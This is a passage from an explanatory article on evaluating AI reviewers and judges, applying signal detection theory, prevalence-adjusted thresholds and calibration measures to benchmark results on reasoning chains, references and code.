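| A citation | Two models that read the cited paper, and a third if they disagree | The models misread the paper |
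| Numbers | GPT-4.1 turns the objection into a calculation, and Python runs it | The calculation is correct but tests the wrong thing |
| Mathematics | Computer algebra and a check of physical units | A model mistranslates the equation, or the objection can't be tested this way |
| Anything else | Three models that read the full paper | The models disagree about what counts as a flaw |

The mathematics check may also favour Skepthical, the team's own AI reviewer and one of the twelve reviewers tested. The check is a component of Skepthical, which runs its mathematical claims through it while writing reviews.

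On the last type of objection, the three models' votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, far below the 0.9 for matching, because there is no list to check against. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand. The judges can also call an objection ambiguous, and it then doesn't count as false. Leaving out tentative objections and not counting ambiguous ones as false both tend to lower the number of false objections, but they also avoid penalizing a reviewer for points that are merely debatable.

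Human experts are an alternative, but they're slow and they disagree too. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the criticisms from three AI reviewers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to be correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. To count as correct, a criticism also had to be clearly stated, so some of the rest may be unclear rather than false.

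A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, two people who assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82. Their objection to kappa is reasonable, but the low value does mean that experts often disagree about which criticisms are wrong, and a false-alarm count depends on identifying those.

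### Per objection or per paper

Testers must also choose whether to calculate the false-alarm rate per objection or per paper. Even a sound paper can deserve some criticism, for instance of an unclear sentence, so an objection to one isn't always false. Suppose a reviewer makes ten objections to each sound paper, and each objection has a 10% chance of being false. The rate per objection is then 10%. But if the objections are independent, all ten are right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, so about 65% of sound papers receive at least one false objection.

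Without independence between objections, the rate per objection is an even weaker guide to the rate per paper. The same number of false objections could affect only 10% of papers if they all fall on the same few, or every paper if they are spread one to a paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues report false objections as a share of all objections, and this rate was below 10% for most of their reviewers. The rate can be misleading because it also depends on how many true objections a reviewer makes. On the machine learning papers, a longer prompt cut GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9, but the rate rose from 9% to 13% because total objections fell from 131 to 69. Adding a few safe remarks about typos to every review would lower a reviewer's rate without reducing its number of false objections.

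The better measure depends on the use. An author working through a list of comments wants to know what share of them are wrong. If an editor or a program sends back every paper that receives an objection, the rate per paper, which corresponds to the false-alarm rate, matters more.

### One score for both kinds of mistake

ProcessBench combines its results into a single number. It takes a reviewer's accuracy on flawed solutions, *a*, and its accuracy on correct solutions, *b*, and computes their harmonic mean:

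score = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A reviewer that calls every solution correct scores 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on correct ones. The ordinary average would be 50% even though the reviewer catches no errors, while the harmonic mean is zero.

The drawback is that *a* and *b* are interchangeable. A reviewer with 90% accuracy on flawed solutions and 60% on correct ones scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 72%, and so does a reviewer with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones. The first reviewer raises false alarms on 40% of correct solutions and the second on 10%.

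In one extreme case, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, two small models from 2024, scored 12.6 and 12.7 on the hardest ProcessBench problems, although Llama objected to almost everything and Qwen to very little. Llama found the first wrong step in 26.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 8.3% of correct ones. Qwen found the first wrong step in 6.9% of flawed solutions and accepted 88.0% of correct ones.

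Zheng and colleagues publish both accuracies in an appendix, but their main results give only the combined score. They call it F1, which is confusing because F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision depends on the share of flawed items in the test, so the usual F1 does too, but the ProcessBench score does not.

The term "false positive" is also used inconsistently. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for an objection to something correct, as a doctor does for a healthy patient who tests positive. Other researchers treat a correct step as the positive case. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning with text and images, uses F1 to score how well a model recognises correct steps and "negative F1" to score how well it detects errors. Under that convention, a false positive is a flawed step that the reviewer accepts, and a false negative is a correct step that it rejects.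 A low "false-positive rate" can therefore mean few false alarms or few missed errors, depending on which case the testers treated as positive.

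## Separating the ability to spot flaws from the readiness to reject

A single score like ProcessBench's mixes a reviewer's sensitivity to flaws with its threshold for rejecting work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates the two.

### Two curves and a line

Suppose a single number, a trouble score, represents how much trouble a reviewer finds in each piece of work. Flawed work usually scores higher than sound work, but unusual notation may raise the score of sound work, and a subtle error may barely affect the score of flawed work. Over many items, the scores form two overlapping bell curves, with the one for flawed work further to the right.

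The reviewer draws a line on this scale and rejects everything to the right of it. Moving the line left catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. To catch more flaws and raise fewer false alarms, the reviewer has to get better at telling flawed work from sound work, which moves the curves apart.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the middles of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the position of the line relative to the point halfway between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate:

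d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z gives the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a given percentage of the curve to its left, so z(50%) = 0, z(90%) ≈ 1.28 and z(10%) ≈ −1.28. If a reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 10%, its line is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the sound curve. If it also has a hit rate of 90%, the line is 1.28 below the middle of the flawed curve. The middles are therefore 2.56 apart and the line is halfway between them, so c = 0. A negative c means that the reviewer rejects more readily, a convention that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also uses for AI overseers.

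Reviewer A below has exactly these rates. Reviewer B has the same sensitivity and a lower threshold.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 97.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 28.5% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| c | 0 | −0.71 |
| Correct verdicts, half the items flawed | 90% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts, a tenth flawed | 90% | 74.1% |
| Share of rejections that are right, half flawed | 90% | 77% |
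| Share of rejections that are right, a tenth flawed | 50% | 28% |

The shares in the last row are low because sound items far outnumber flawed ones. Out of every 1,000 items, A rejects 90 flawed and 90 sound ones, while B rejects about 98 flawed and 257 sound ones.

Real models can differ in the same way. Dong and colleagues compared two small models from 2024, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on judging whether a request calls for a software tool. Averaged over requests that needed the tool and requests that didn't, Gemma's accuracy was 65% and Phi's was 64%. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, often wrongly.

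### When d′ and c mislead

The formulas don't work when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, which M. J. Hautus published in 1995, is to calculate the hit rate as (hits + 0.5) ÷ (flawed items + 1). Testers correct the false-alarm rate in the same way.

The correction gives a finite d′, but not a very informative one. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built 48 pairs of backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past data. Each pair had one backtest with a planted flaw and one clean control. With one prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash got all 96 right when it read them as code. The corrected hit and false-alarm rates are 48.5 ÷ 49 ≈ 99% and 0.5 ÷ 49 ≈ 1%, which makes d′ 4.64. A perfect score on ten times as many items would make it 6.16, so for a reviewer this good, d′ mostly reflects the size of the test.

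A small test also can't show that false alarms are rare. A reviewer that raises none on 48 clean controls could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 7.4%, according to the paper's 95% interval. At that rate, if only 2% of real backtests were flawed and the reviewer caught all of them, nearly four in five of its rejections would be wrong. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 clean controls with no false alarms.

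Another problem is that the two curves may differ in width. A test that mixes blatant and subtle errors probably widens the flawed curve. Suppose the sound curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the flawed curve is 1.5 times as wide, and their means are 2.5 apart. The same reviewer's d′ then depends on where it puts its line.

| Position of the line | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ by the formula |
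|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 50% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.6% | 2.50 |

Only the reviewer's threshold for rejecting changes across these rows, but anyone who compared them would conclude that the reviewer gets worse at spotting flaws as it becomes readier to reject.

Testers can guard against this by asking for a graded score instead of a yes or no. One run then gives the hit and false-alarm rates at many cutoffs, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives an ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher trouble score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the shape of the score distributions. Testers can also plot z(H) against z(FA). If the scores for flawed and sound items form bell curves of equal width, the result is a straight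 line with a slope of 1. If the slope is below 1, the curve for flawed items is wider.

The value of c also depends on which errors the testers plant, as Dong and colleagues point out, because c measures the line's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, and different errors move that midpoint. Suppose that reviewer A keeps its line where it is, with 10% false alarms, but the testers switch to subtler errors that are only 1 standard deviation above sound work instead of 2.56. A's hit rate falls to 39%, and its c rises from 0 to 0.78. Judged by c, A has become much more lenient, although it treats every sound paper as before. So c is useful for comparing reviewers on the same items, or one reviewer under different instructions, but not for comparing results across benchmarks.

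Finally, d′ requires hits and false alarms to count the same kind of response. When Ulesov and colleagues gave DeepSeek no list of possible flaws, it scored hits on 35 of the 48 flawed code items and false alarms on 45 of the 48 clean ones. A hit seems to require identifying the right type of flaw, while any objection to a clean item is a false alarm. These counts would give a negative d′, but that wouldn't show that the model objects more often to clean code than to flawed code. Testers who want d′ should calculate it from all rejections, whatever the reason given, and separately report how often the model rejects flawed items for the right reason.

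### Language models as signal detectors

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well the theory fits three small language models: Llama 3 8B with and without instruction tuning, and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Each model answered 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. In place of a trouble score, Cacioli used the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

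Temperature changed both the threshold and sensitivity, though Cacioli had expected it to change only the threshold. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models got fewer questions right. The untuned Llama fell from 59% correct to 34% on one set of questions. Because temperature changes the answers themselves, it can't be used to vary strictness alone.

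The slopes on the z plot were below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and as low as 0.52. This suggests that the curve for right answers is wider than the curve for wrong ones, so the simple formula for d′, which assumes equal widths, isn't reliable here. The evidence is weaker for the untuned Llama, because a second way of estimating the ratio of the widths gave a value above 1.

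On one set of questions, instruction tuning changed Llama's threshold by 0.48 and its sensitivity by only about 0.06. Telling the models to be cautious or liberal did not produce a graded shift in the threshold. The cautious prompt made the two tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and lowered their sensitivity.

These results don't give a d′ or a c for any reviewer. The models answered questions and never judged anyone else's work, and Cacioli calculated their thresholds from word probabilities, not from decisions to accept or reject. Word probabilities reflect fluency as well as truth. In most conditions, the models gave their own wrong answers a higher probability than the correct answers in the official wording. Anyone testing reviewers should still check that the curves are equally wide and not assume that a new setting or prompt moves only the threshold.

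Dong and colleagues separated ability from readiness more cleanly. They nudged the internal activations of four models toward using a tool, then trained each original model to imitate its nudged copy. This moved the threshold without a significant change in sensitivity. On other benchmarks, the models that had been too reluctant to act became more accurate, by up to six points. Those that had been too ready to act mostly stayed the same or got worse, in one case by about ten points. This is what the theory predicts, since moving a threshold helps only if it was in the wrong place.

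### Where the threshold should be

The right place depends on how common flaws are and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the prevalence, the share of items that are flawed. For any trouble score, let L be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier that score is for flawed work than for sound work. The odds that an item with this score is flawed are then

odds = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × L.

Rejecting the item is the better choice when

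(chance it is flawed) × (cost of a miss) > (chance it is sound) × (cost of a false alarm).

Dividing both sides by the chance that it is sound and by the cost of a miss turns the left side into the odds. Putting in the formula for the odds then gives the rule: reject when

L > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If the two bell curves are equally wide, the likelihood ratio at the line is e raised to the power d′ × c. The best c is therefore the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′.

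If half the items are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the right-hand side is 1 and the best c is 0, which is A's threshold. If only a tenth are flawed, the right-hand side is 9, and the best c for a reviewer with A's sensitivity is 2.20 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.86. That gives a hit rate of about 66% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. In 1,000 items, a reviewer with this threshold makes about 48 mistakes, compared with 100 for A and 259 for B. At this prevalence, A's verdicts are no more accurate than accepting everything, which would also produce 100 mistakes.

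A can still be useful, because a miss often does more harm than a false alarm. At a prevalence of 10%, A's threshold is best if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and B's is best if a miss is about 56 times as harmful.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for checking references, shows how this affects real models. It tested models on entries from reference lists, some valid and some with errors such as swapped authors or an invented conference. In the main set, 54% of the 1,119 entries were faulty, whereas the paper estimates that about 2% are faulty in real submissions. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are the paper's results, and the rest are calculated from them using the formulas above.

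| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Share of rejections that are right at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 2.37 | −0.19 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.34 | −0.15 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 1.58 | 0.85 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 1.47 | 0.01 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.82 | −0.94 | 3% |

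DeepSeek catches about as many faulty references as the Claude models, but it also flags 70% of valid ones. Gemini is slightly better than GPT-5.4 at telling faulty references from valid ones, but it catches far fewer faulty references because its threshold for rejecting them is much higher.

When 2% of references are faulty, Gemini's rejections are right most often. The Claude models are much better at telling good references from bad, but they reject too readily when nearly every reference is valid. If Opus raised its threshold until it flagged only 5% of valid references, as Gemini does, it should still catch about 75% of the faulty ones, assuming its curves for valid and faulty references are equally wide. About 24% of its rejections would then be right.

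A test with half its items flawed can show how well a reviewer separates flawed work from sound work. Judging whether the reviewer's threshold for rejecting work suits real use also requires knowing how common flaws are in that setting and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Prevalence is hard to know, but users can estimate it from the share of items that a reviewer rejects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the underlying relation for a judge that passes or fails answers. In terms of rejections, it is

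share rejected = p × H + (1 − p) × FA,

so p = (share rejected − FA) ÷ (H − FA). If A rejects 18% of a journal's submissions, about (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 10% are flawed. This only works if the rates from the test hold for the journal's papers. If A's false-alarm rate there is 12% instead of 10%, the true figure is under 8%.

### Whether reviewers adjust to how common flaws are

People adjust their thresholds without being told to. In visual search experiments, and among airport baggage screeners, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, largely because they become less ready to report one. By the rule above, a higher threshold is sensible when flaws are rare and both mistakes are equally bad. But at an airport, missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag. The artificial blips on the air-defence radar screens that inspired Weinberg helped counter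 this tendency to miss targets by making them less rare.

A language model that judges each item in a fresh conversation gets no information from the other items about how common flaws are. Unless the prompt states the rate, the model's verdicts depend on an assumed one.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how models use information about how common something is, though the task was to detect AI-written text rather than flaws. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, in versions before and after post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant), judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, whatever the text.

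None of the models came close to that. Before post-training, they multiplied their odds by 1.2 to 4 on average. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, multiplying their odds by factors ranging from about 40 to more than 50,000. The prompt's wording also had a large effect on these factors. Gemma 3 4B's fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the prompt named the share of human texts first. Some of the overreaction arises because post-trained models give more extreme odds in response to the texts as well as to the stated share.

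The stated share did mainly affect the threshold, c. It moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the right direction, while sensitivity, d′, changed by only 0.14 on average. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share.

Some evidence also comes from flaw-finding. When Ulesov and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a list of possible flaws, it wrongly flagged 10 of the 48 clean code items. When they also told it that clean backtests are common, it flagged none of the clean items and still caught all 48 flawed ones. GPT-4o mini, a budget model from 2024, flagged 38 of the 48 clean items even with that hint.

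A higher threshold alone could explain why DeepSeek's false alarms fell with the hint while its hits didn't, although the result looks like improved sensitivity. By raising its threshold, a reviewer with a constant d′ of 4 could go from 99.9% hits and 20.8% false alarms to 98.3% hits and 3% false alarms. It would still catch all 48 flawed items about 44% of the time. The flaws were too easy to show how much the hint raised the risk of missing one. A better test would use harder flaws, tell the reviewer that 2%, 10% or 50% of items are flawed, and check whether its threshold moves by the right amount.

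A model's threshold for rejecting answers can also be too high for how common flaws are. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B checked its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. If wrong answers count as the signal, its d′ was 1.67 and its c was 1.34. (The paper counts right answers as the signal, so its c has the opposite sign.) About a quarter of the answers were wrong, so the best c would be about 0.67 if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Gemma therefore accepted its own answers too readily, even given that most of them were right.

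### Stated confidence

Many reviewers also state how confident they are, which is separate from their threshold for rejecting a paper. Two reviewers can both give a paper a 40% chance of being flawed, and one rejects it while the other accepts it.

Accurate probabilities are very useful, because they let the user choose the threshold. If a reviewer gives a probability q that an item is flawed, the user should reject the item when

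q > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

With equal costs the cut-off is 50%, and if a miss costs nine times as much it is 10%.

To check whether the probabilities are accurate, testers group items by the reviewer's stated probability of a flaw, then compare that probability with the share of items in each group that were flawed. Plotting one against the other gives a calibration curve, which is a straight diagonal for a perfectly calibrated reviewer. The Brier score sums up accuracy in one number, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for flawed, 0 for sound). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

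| Stated probability of a flaw | Items | Flawed | Share flawed | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 8 × 0.9² + 32 × 0.1² = 6.8 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² = 4.8 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 30 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² = 8.4 |

The squared errors add up to 20, so the Brier score is 0.20. This reviewer is overconfident at both ends of the scale. But if it had stated 20%, 40% and 75% instead, its score would have improved only to 0.187. Most of the score comes from its limited ability to separate flawed items from sound ones, which better calibration can't fix.

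Another common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed share, weighted by the number of items in each group. In this example it is 10 percentage points.

Calibration also depends on how common flaws are. If a reviewer is well calibrated on a test where half the items are flawed, an item it rates 80% likely to be flawed has odds of 4 to 1 of being flawed. Where only a tenth of the items are flawed, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. A reviewer that still says 80% is badly overconfident.

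On the reference-checking test, the two Claude models had the lowest calibration errors, at 4 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's error was 20 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 30 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 32. Gemini raised the fewest false alarms of the five but was among the worst calibrated, perhaps because it was confident about many of the faulty references it accepted.

High confidence is a poor guarantee against false alarms. Ulesov and colleagues looked at audits with a stated confidence above 85% (94% on average). Of those that concerned clean controls, 35% were false alarms. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Jev, a model that checks claims and returns a probability instead of text. Its Brier score of 0.153 is well below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, but claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported were supported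 29% of the time.

More evidence exists on how models rate their own answers, though it may not carry over to judging other people's work. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

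*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers newer models from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 167 wrong answers, 72% came with a stated confidence above 80%. That figure is weak evidence of overconfidence by itself, because a model that answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated, even though all 100 of its wrong answers were confident. The paper's stronger evidence is that models often stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often than that.

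Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can tell its correct proofs from its flawed ones. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove research-level results in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence in each proof. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2 points, but an external checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. The model could get such a low calibration error by stating a very low confidence every time.

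Conversely, a reviewer can rank items well while its probabilities are far off. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had AI judges state the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarising. Brier scores in the main group of eight small models ranged from 0.125 to 0.875, depending on the judge and the task. A correction fitted on one task often failed on another and did harm in 34% of cases. Fitting a simpler correction to just 16 labeled examples from the new task reduced the harmful cases to 9%. Most users could label that many examples from their own papers or code.

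Some developers infer a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to the words of its verdict, instead of asking the model. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that these probabilities cluster above 99.9% when the model has to answer in a fixed format, so they are almost useless for telling a safe verdict from a doubtful one. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

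## Results on reasoning chains and code

A reasoning chain is the step-by-step working that leads to an answer. Developers use AI reviewers to check these chains, either to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model for good steps during training. Most of the tests use mathematics, probably because experts can usually agree on whether a step is right.

### Four benchmarks for reasoning

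Only one of the four best-known benchmarks plants its errors. The others use mistakes that language models made while solving problems.

| Benchmark | Year | Errors | The reviewer's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | 2023 | Natural | Find the first wrong step |
| ProcessBench | 2024 | Natural | Find the first wrong step or accept the solution |
| PRMBench | 2025 | Planted by a language model and checked by people | Judge every step |
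| Hard2Verify | 2025 | Natural | Judge every step, or find the first wrong one |

BIG-Bench Mistake, by Tyen and colleagues, has five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports scores of 17% to 62% for GPT-4, depending on the task, and 64% to 92% for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. In word sorting, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found 51% of the first errors and the non-reasoning version found 3%, but both scored 76% on arithmetic.

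To build PRMBench, a language model adds errors from a fixed list of types to correct solutions, and people check that each error fits its type. According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench rates models on "simplicity, soundness and sensitivity", but this "sensitivity" isn't d′.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test than ProcessBench. It uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

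### Equal scores, unequal ability

Hard2Verify uses the ProcessBench score, the harmonic mean of a reviewer's accuracy on flawed work and its accuracy on correct work. But Pandit and colleagues also publish the ordinary average, and together the two numbers reveal both accuracies. If *A* is the average and *F* the harmonic mean, the accuracies are

*A* ± √(*A*² − *AF*).

When Claude Sonnet 4 judged single steps, *A* was 70.6% and *F* was 60.4%, so its two accuracies were 97.5% and 43.7%. The formula doesn't show which of them belongs to correct steps. This affects the threshold but not d′. The table gives the results of the same calculation for five of the 29 models.

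| Reviewer | Combined score | The two accuracies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 94.3% and 78.7% | 2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 97.5% and 43.7% | 1.80 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 80.0% and 48.4% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 42.8 | 96.0% and 27.6% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 98.2% and 14.1% | 1.03 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and UniversalPRM, a small model trained to score steps, have nearly the same combined score, but Claude is far better at telling wrong steps from right ones. GPT-4.1 has a slightly higher d′ than UniversalPRM but less than half its combined score, mainly because of GPT-4.1's threshold for marking a step as wrong. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker reviewers marked nearly every step as correct, so the 14.1% is presumably GPT-4.1's hit rate. A leaderboard sorted by the combined score therefore partly ranks reviewers by their thresholds.

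All five of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Models trained to score steps seem to have made little progress on ProcessBench since then. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which came out in early 2025, still had the best overall result among the step-scoring models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

*LSR-Ben* found that both step-scoring models and general-purpose models are much worse at finding errors in science and logic than in mathematics. Step-scoring models overlook too many errors, while general-purpose models, by comparison, flag too many.

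*SLMJury* (2026) reports that small general-purpose models lean towards accepting answers. For the three best judges it tested, 60% to 65% of the mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers. That share is an imperfect measure of a judge's threshold for accepting answers, because it also depends on how many answers were wrong. For example, if 60% of the answers are wrong, a judge that errs on 10% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will make 60% of its mistakes by accepting wrong answers.

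### Wrong answers that match their working

A reviewer can reject a solution because the final answer looks wrong, without checking the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues designed their edits to detect this when they audited CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability that counts a solution only if its answer is right and an AI judge approves the reasoning.

They tested each of their 720 correct solutions in five variants, the original and four edited copies. They made the edits by simple text replacement, so no language model could leave traces of its style. Each judge assessed each variant three times, and the majority verdict counted. The metric's designers chose R1-distill, a small model based on DeepSeek-R1, as their judge. The other two judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, are larger and newer. The table gives the share of solutions each judge accepted.

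| Variant | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed mid-chain, final answer right | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the chain deleted, final answer right | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Final answer wrong, chain unchanged | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Same wrong answer carried through the chain | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge, but the two larger judges rejected most solutions when only the final answer was changed. However, a judge can catch a wrong final answer just by noticing that it doesn't match the working above it.

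This clue is absent in the last row, where the wrong number replaces the right one everywhere. These solutions contain more errors than those in the row above, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted them more often, and Qwen3.6 accepted over half. Qwen3.6 accepted near misses most often, with a rate of 71% for wrong answers within 1% of the right one and 26% for those more than double it. R1-distill accepted the consistent errors less often than the inconsistent ones, but it accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

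The differences between rows are differences in sensitivity, not threshold, because each judge had the same instructions and clean controls in every row. Qwen3.6's d′ is 2.42 for a wrong final answer, 1.91 for a consistent one, and about zero for a changed number in the middle.

The zero is probably too harsh, because some of the edits may be harmless slips in a side calculation. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand that each changed number affected later steps, and on four of the five sets of problems the typical chain was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, which is many pages of text. This doubt doesn't apply to the consistent wrong answers, which are wrong whatever else the chain contains.

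The voting rule can change the threshold without changing the judge. The table shows how this affects Qwen3.6 on solutions with a wrong final answer and an unchanged reasoning chain.

| A solution passes if | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three judgments approves | 32.8% | 0.6% | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| more approve than reject | 65.7% | 2.2% | 2.42 | 0.81 |
| all three approve | 92.2% | 18.8% | 2.30 | −0.27 |

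Changing the voting rule moves the threshold a long way but changes sensitivity fairly little. Some of the extra rejections under the strictest rule are accidental, because that rule counts a judgment that ends without a verdict as a rejection. No voting rule helped detect changed numbers. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3.6 accepted 81.0% of the solutions with changed numbers and 81.2% of the originals.

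People also let the conclusion affect how they judge the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning had a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

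When the AI's verdict matched the benchmark's, 4% of participants reported an error in clean reasoning and 55% reported one in reasoning with a contradiction. When the verdict was wrong by the benchmark's standard, the figures were 27% and 82%. d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.53 and c fell from 0.81 to −0.15, so a wrong verdict mainly made people more willing to report an error. This is partly reasonable, since reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict may well contain an error even if nobody planted one.

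### Missing steps

Park and colleagues also gave the reasoning to AI reviewers. Across six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, hit rates were 70% to 94% for contradictions, 50% to 88% for invented details and 30% to 68% for omissions.

They then ran the check five times on each of 50 chains per type of error. The reviewer caught the contradictions in 100% of these calls, the invented details in 95.6% and the omissions in 28.4%. Park and colleagues describe the detection of omissions as unstable, but their figures suggest more that the reviewer consistently misses particular omissions. If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of catching each omission, five calls would catch 1 − 0.716⁵ ≈ 81% of them at least once, but the actual figure was 42%. The reviewer caught those omissions in about two-thirds of calls and missed the other 58% every time, so asking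 the same model again won't do much to catch the rest.

Changing the prompt did help. Park and colleagues compared three prompts: a generic one that asks whether the reasoning has a factual or logical error, one that defines the three types of error, and one that also tells the reviewer to look for missing premises.

| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions caught | d′ | c | Contradictions caught | d′ | c |
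|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 75% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Defines the error types | 20% | 79% | 1.65 | 0.02 | 98% | 2.90 | −0.61 |
| Targets omissions | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82% | 0.92 | −0.46 |

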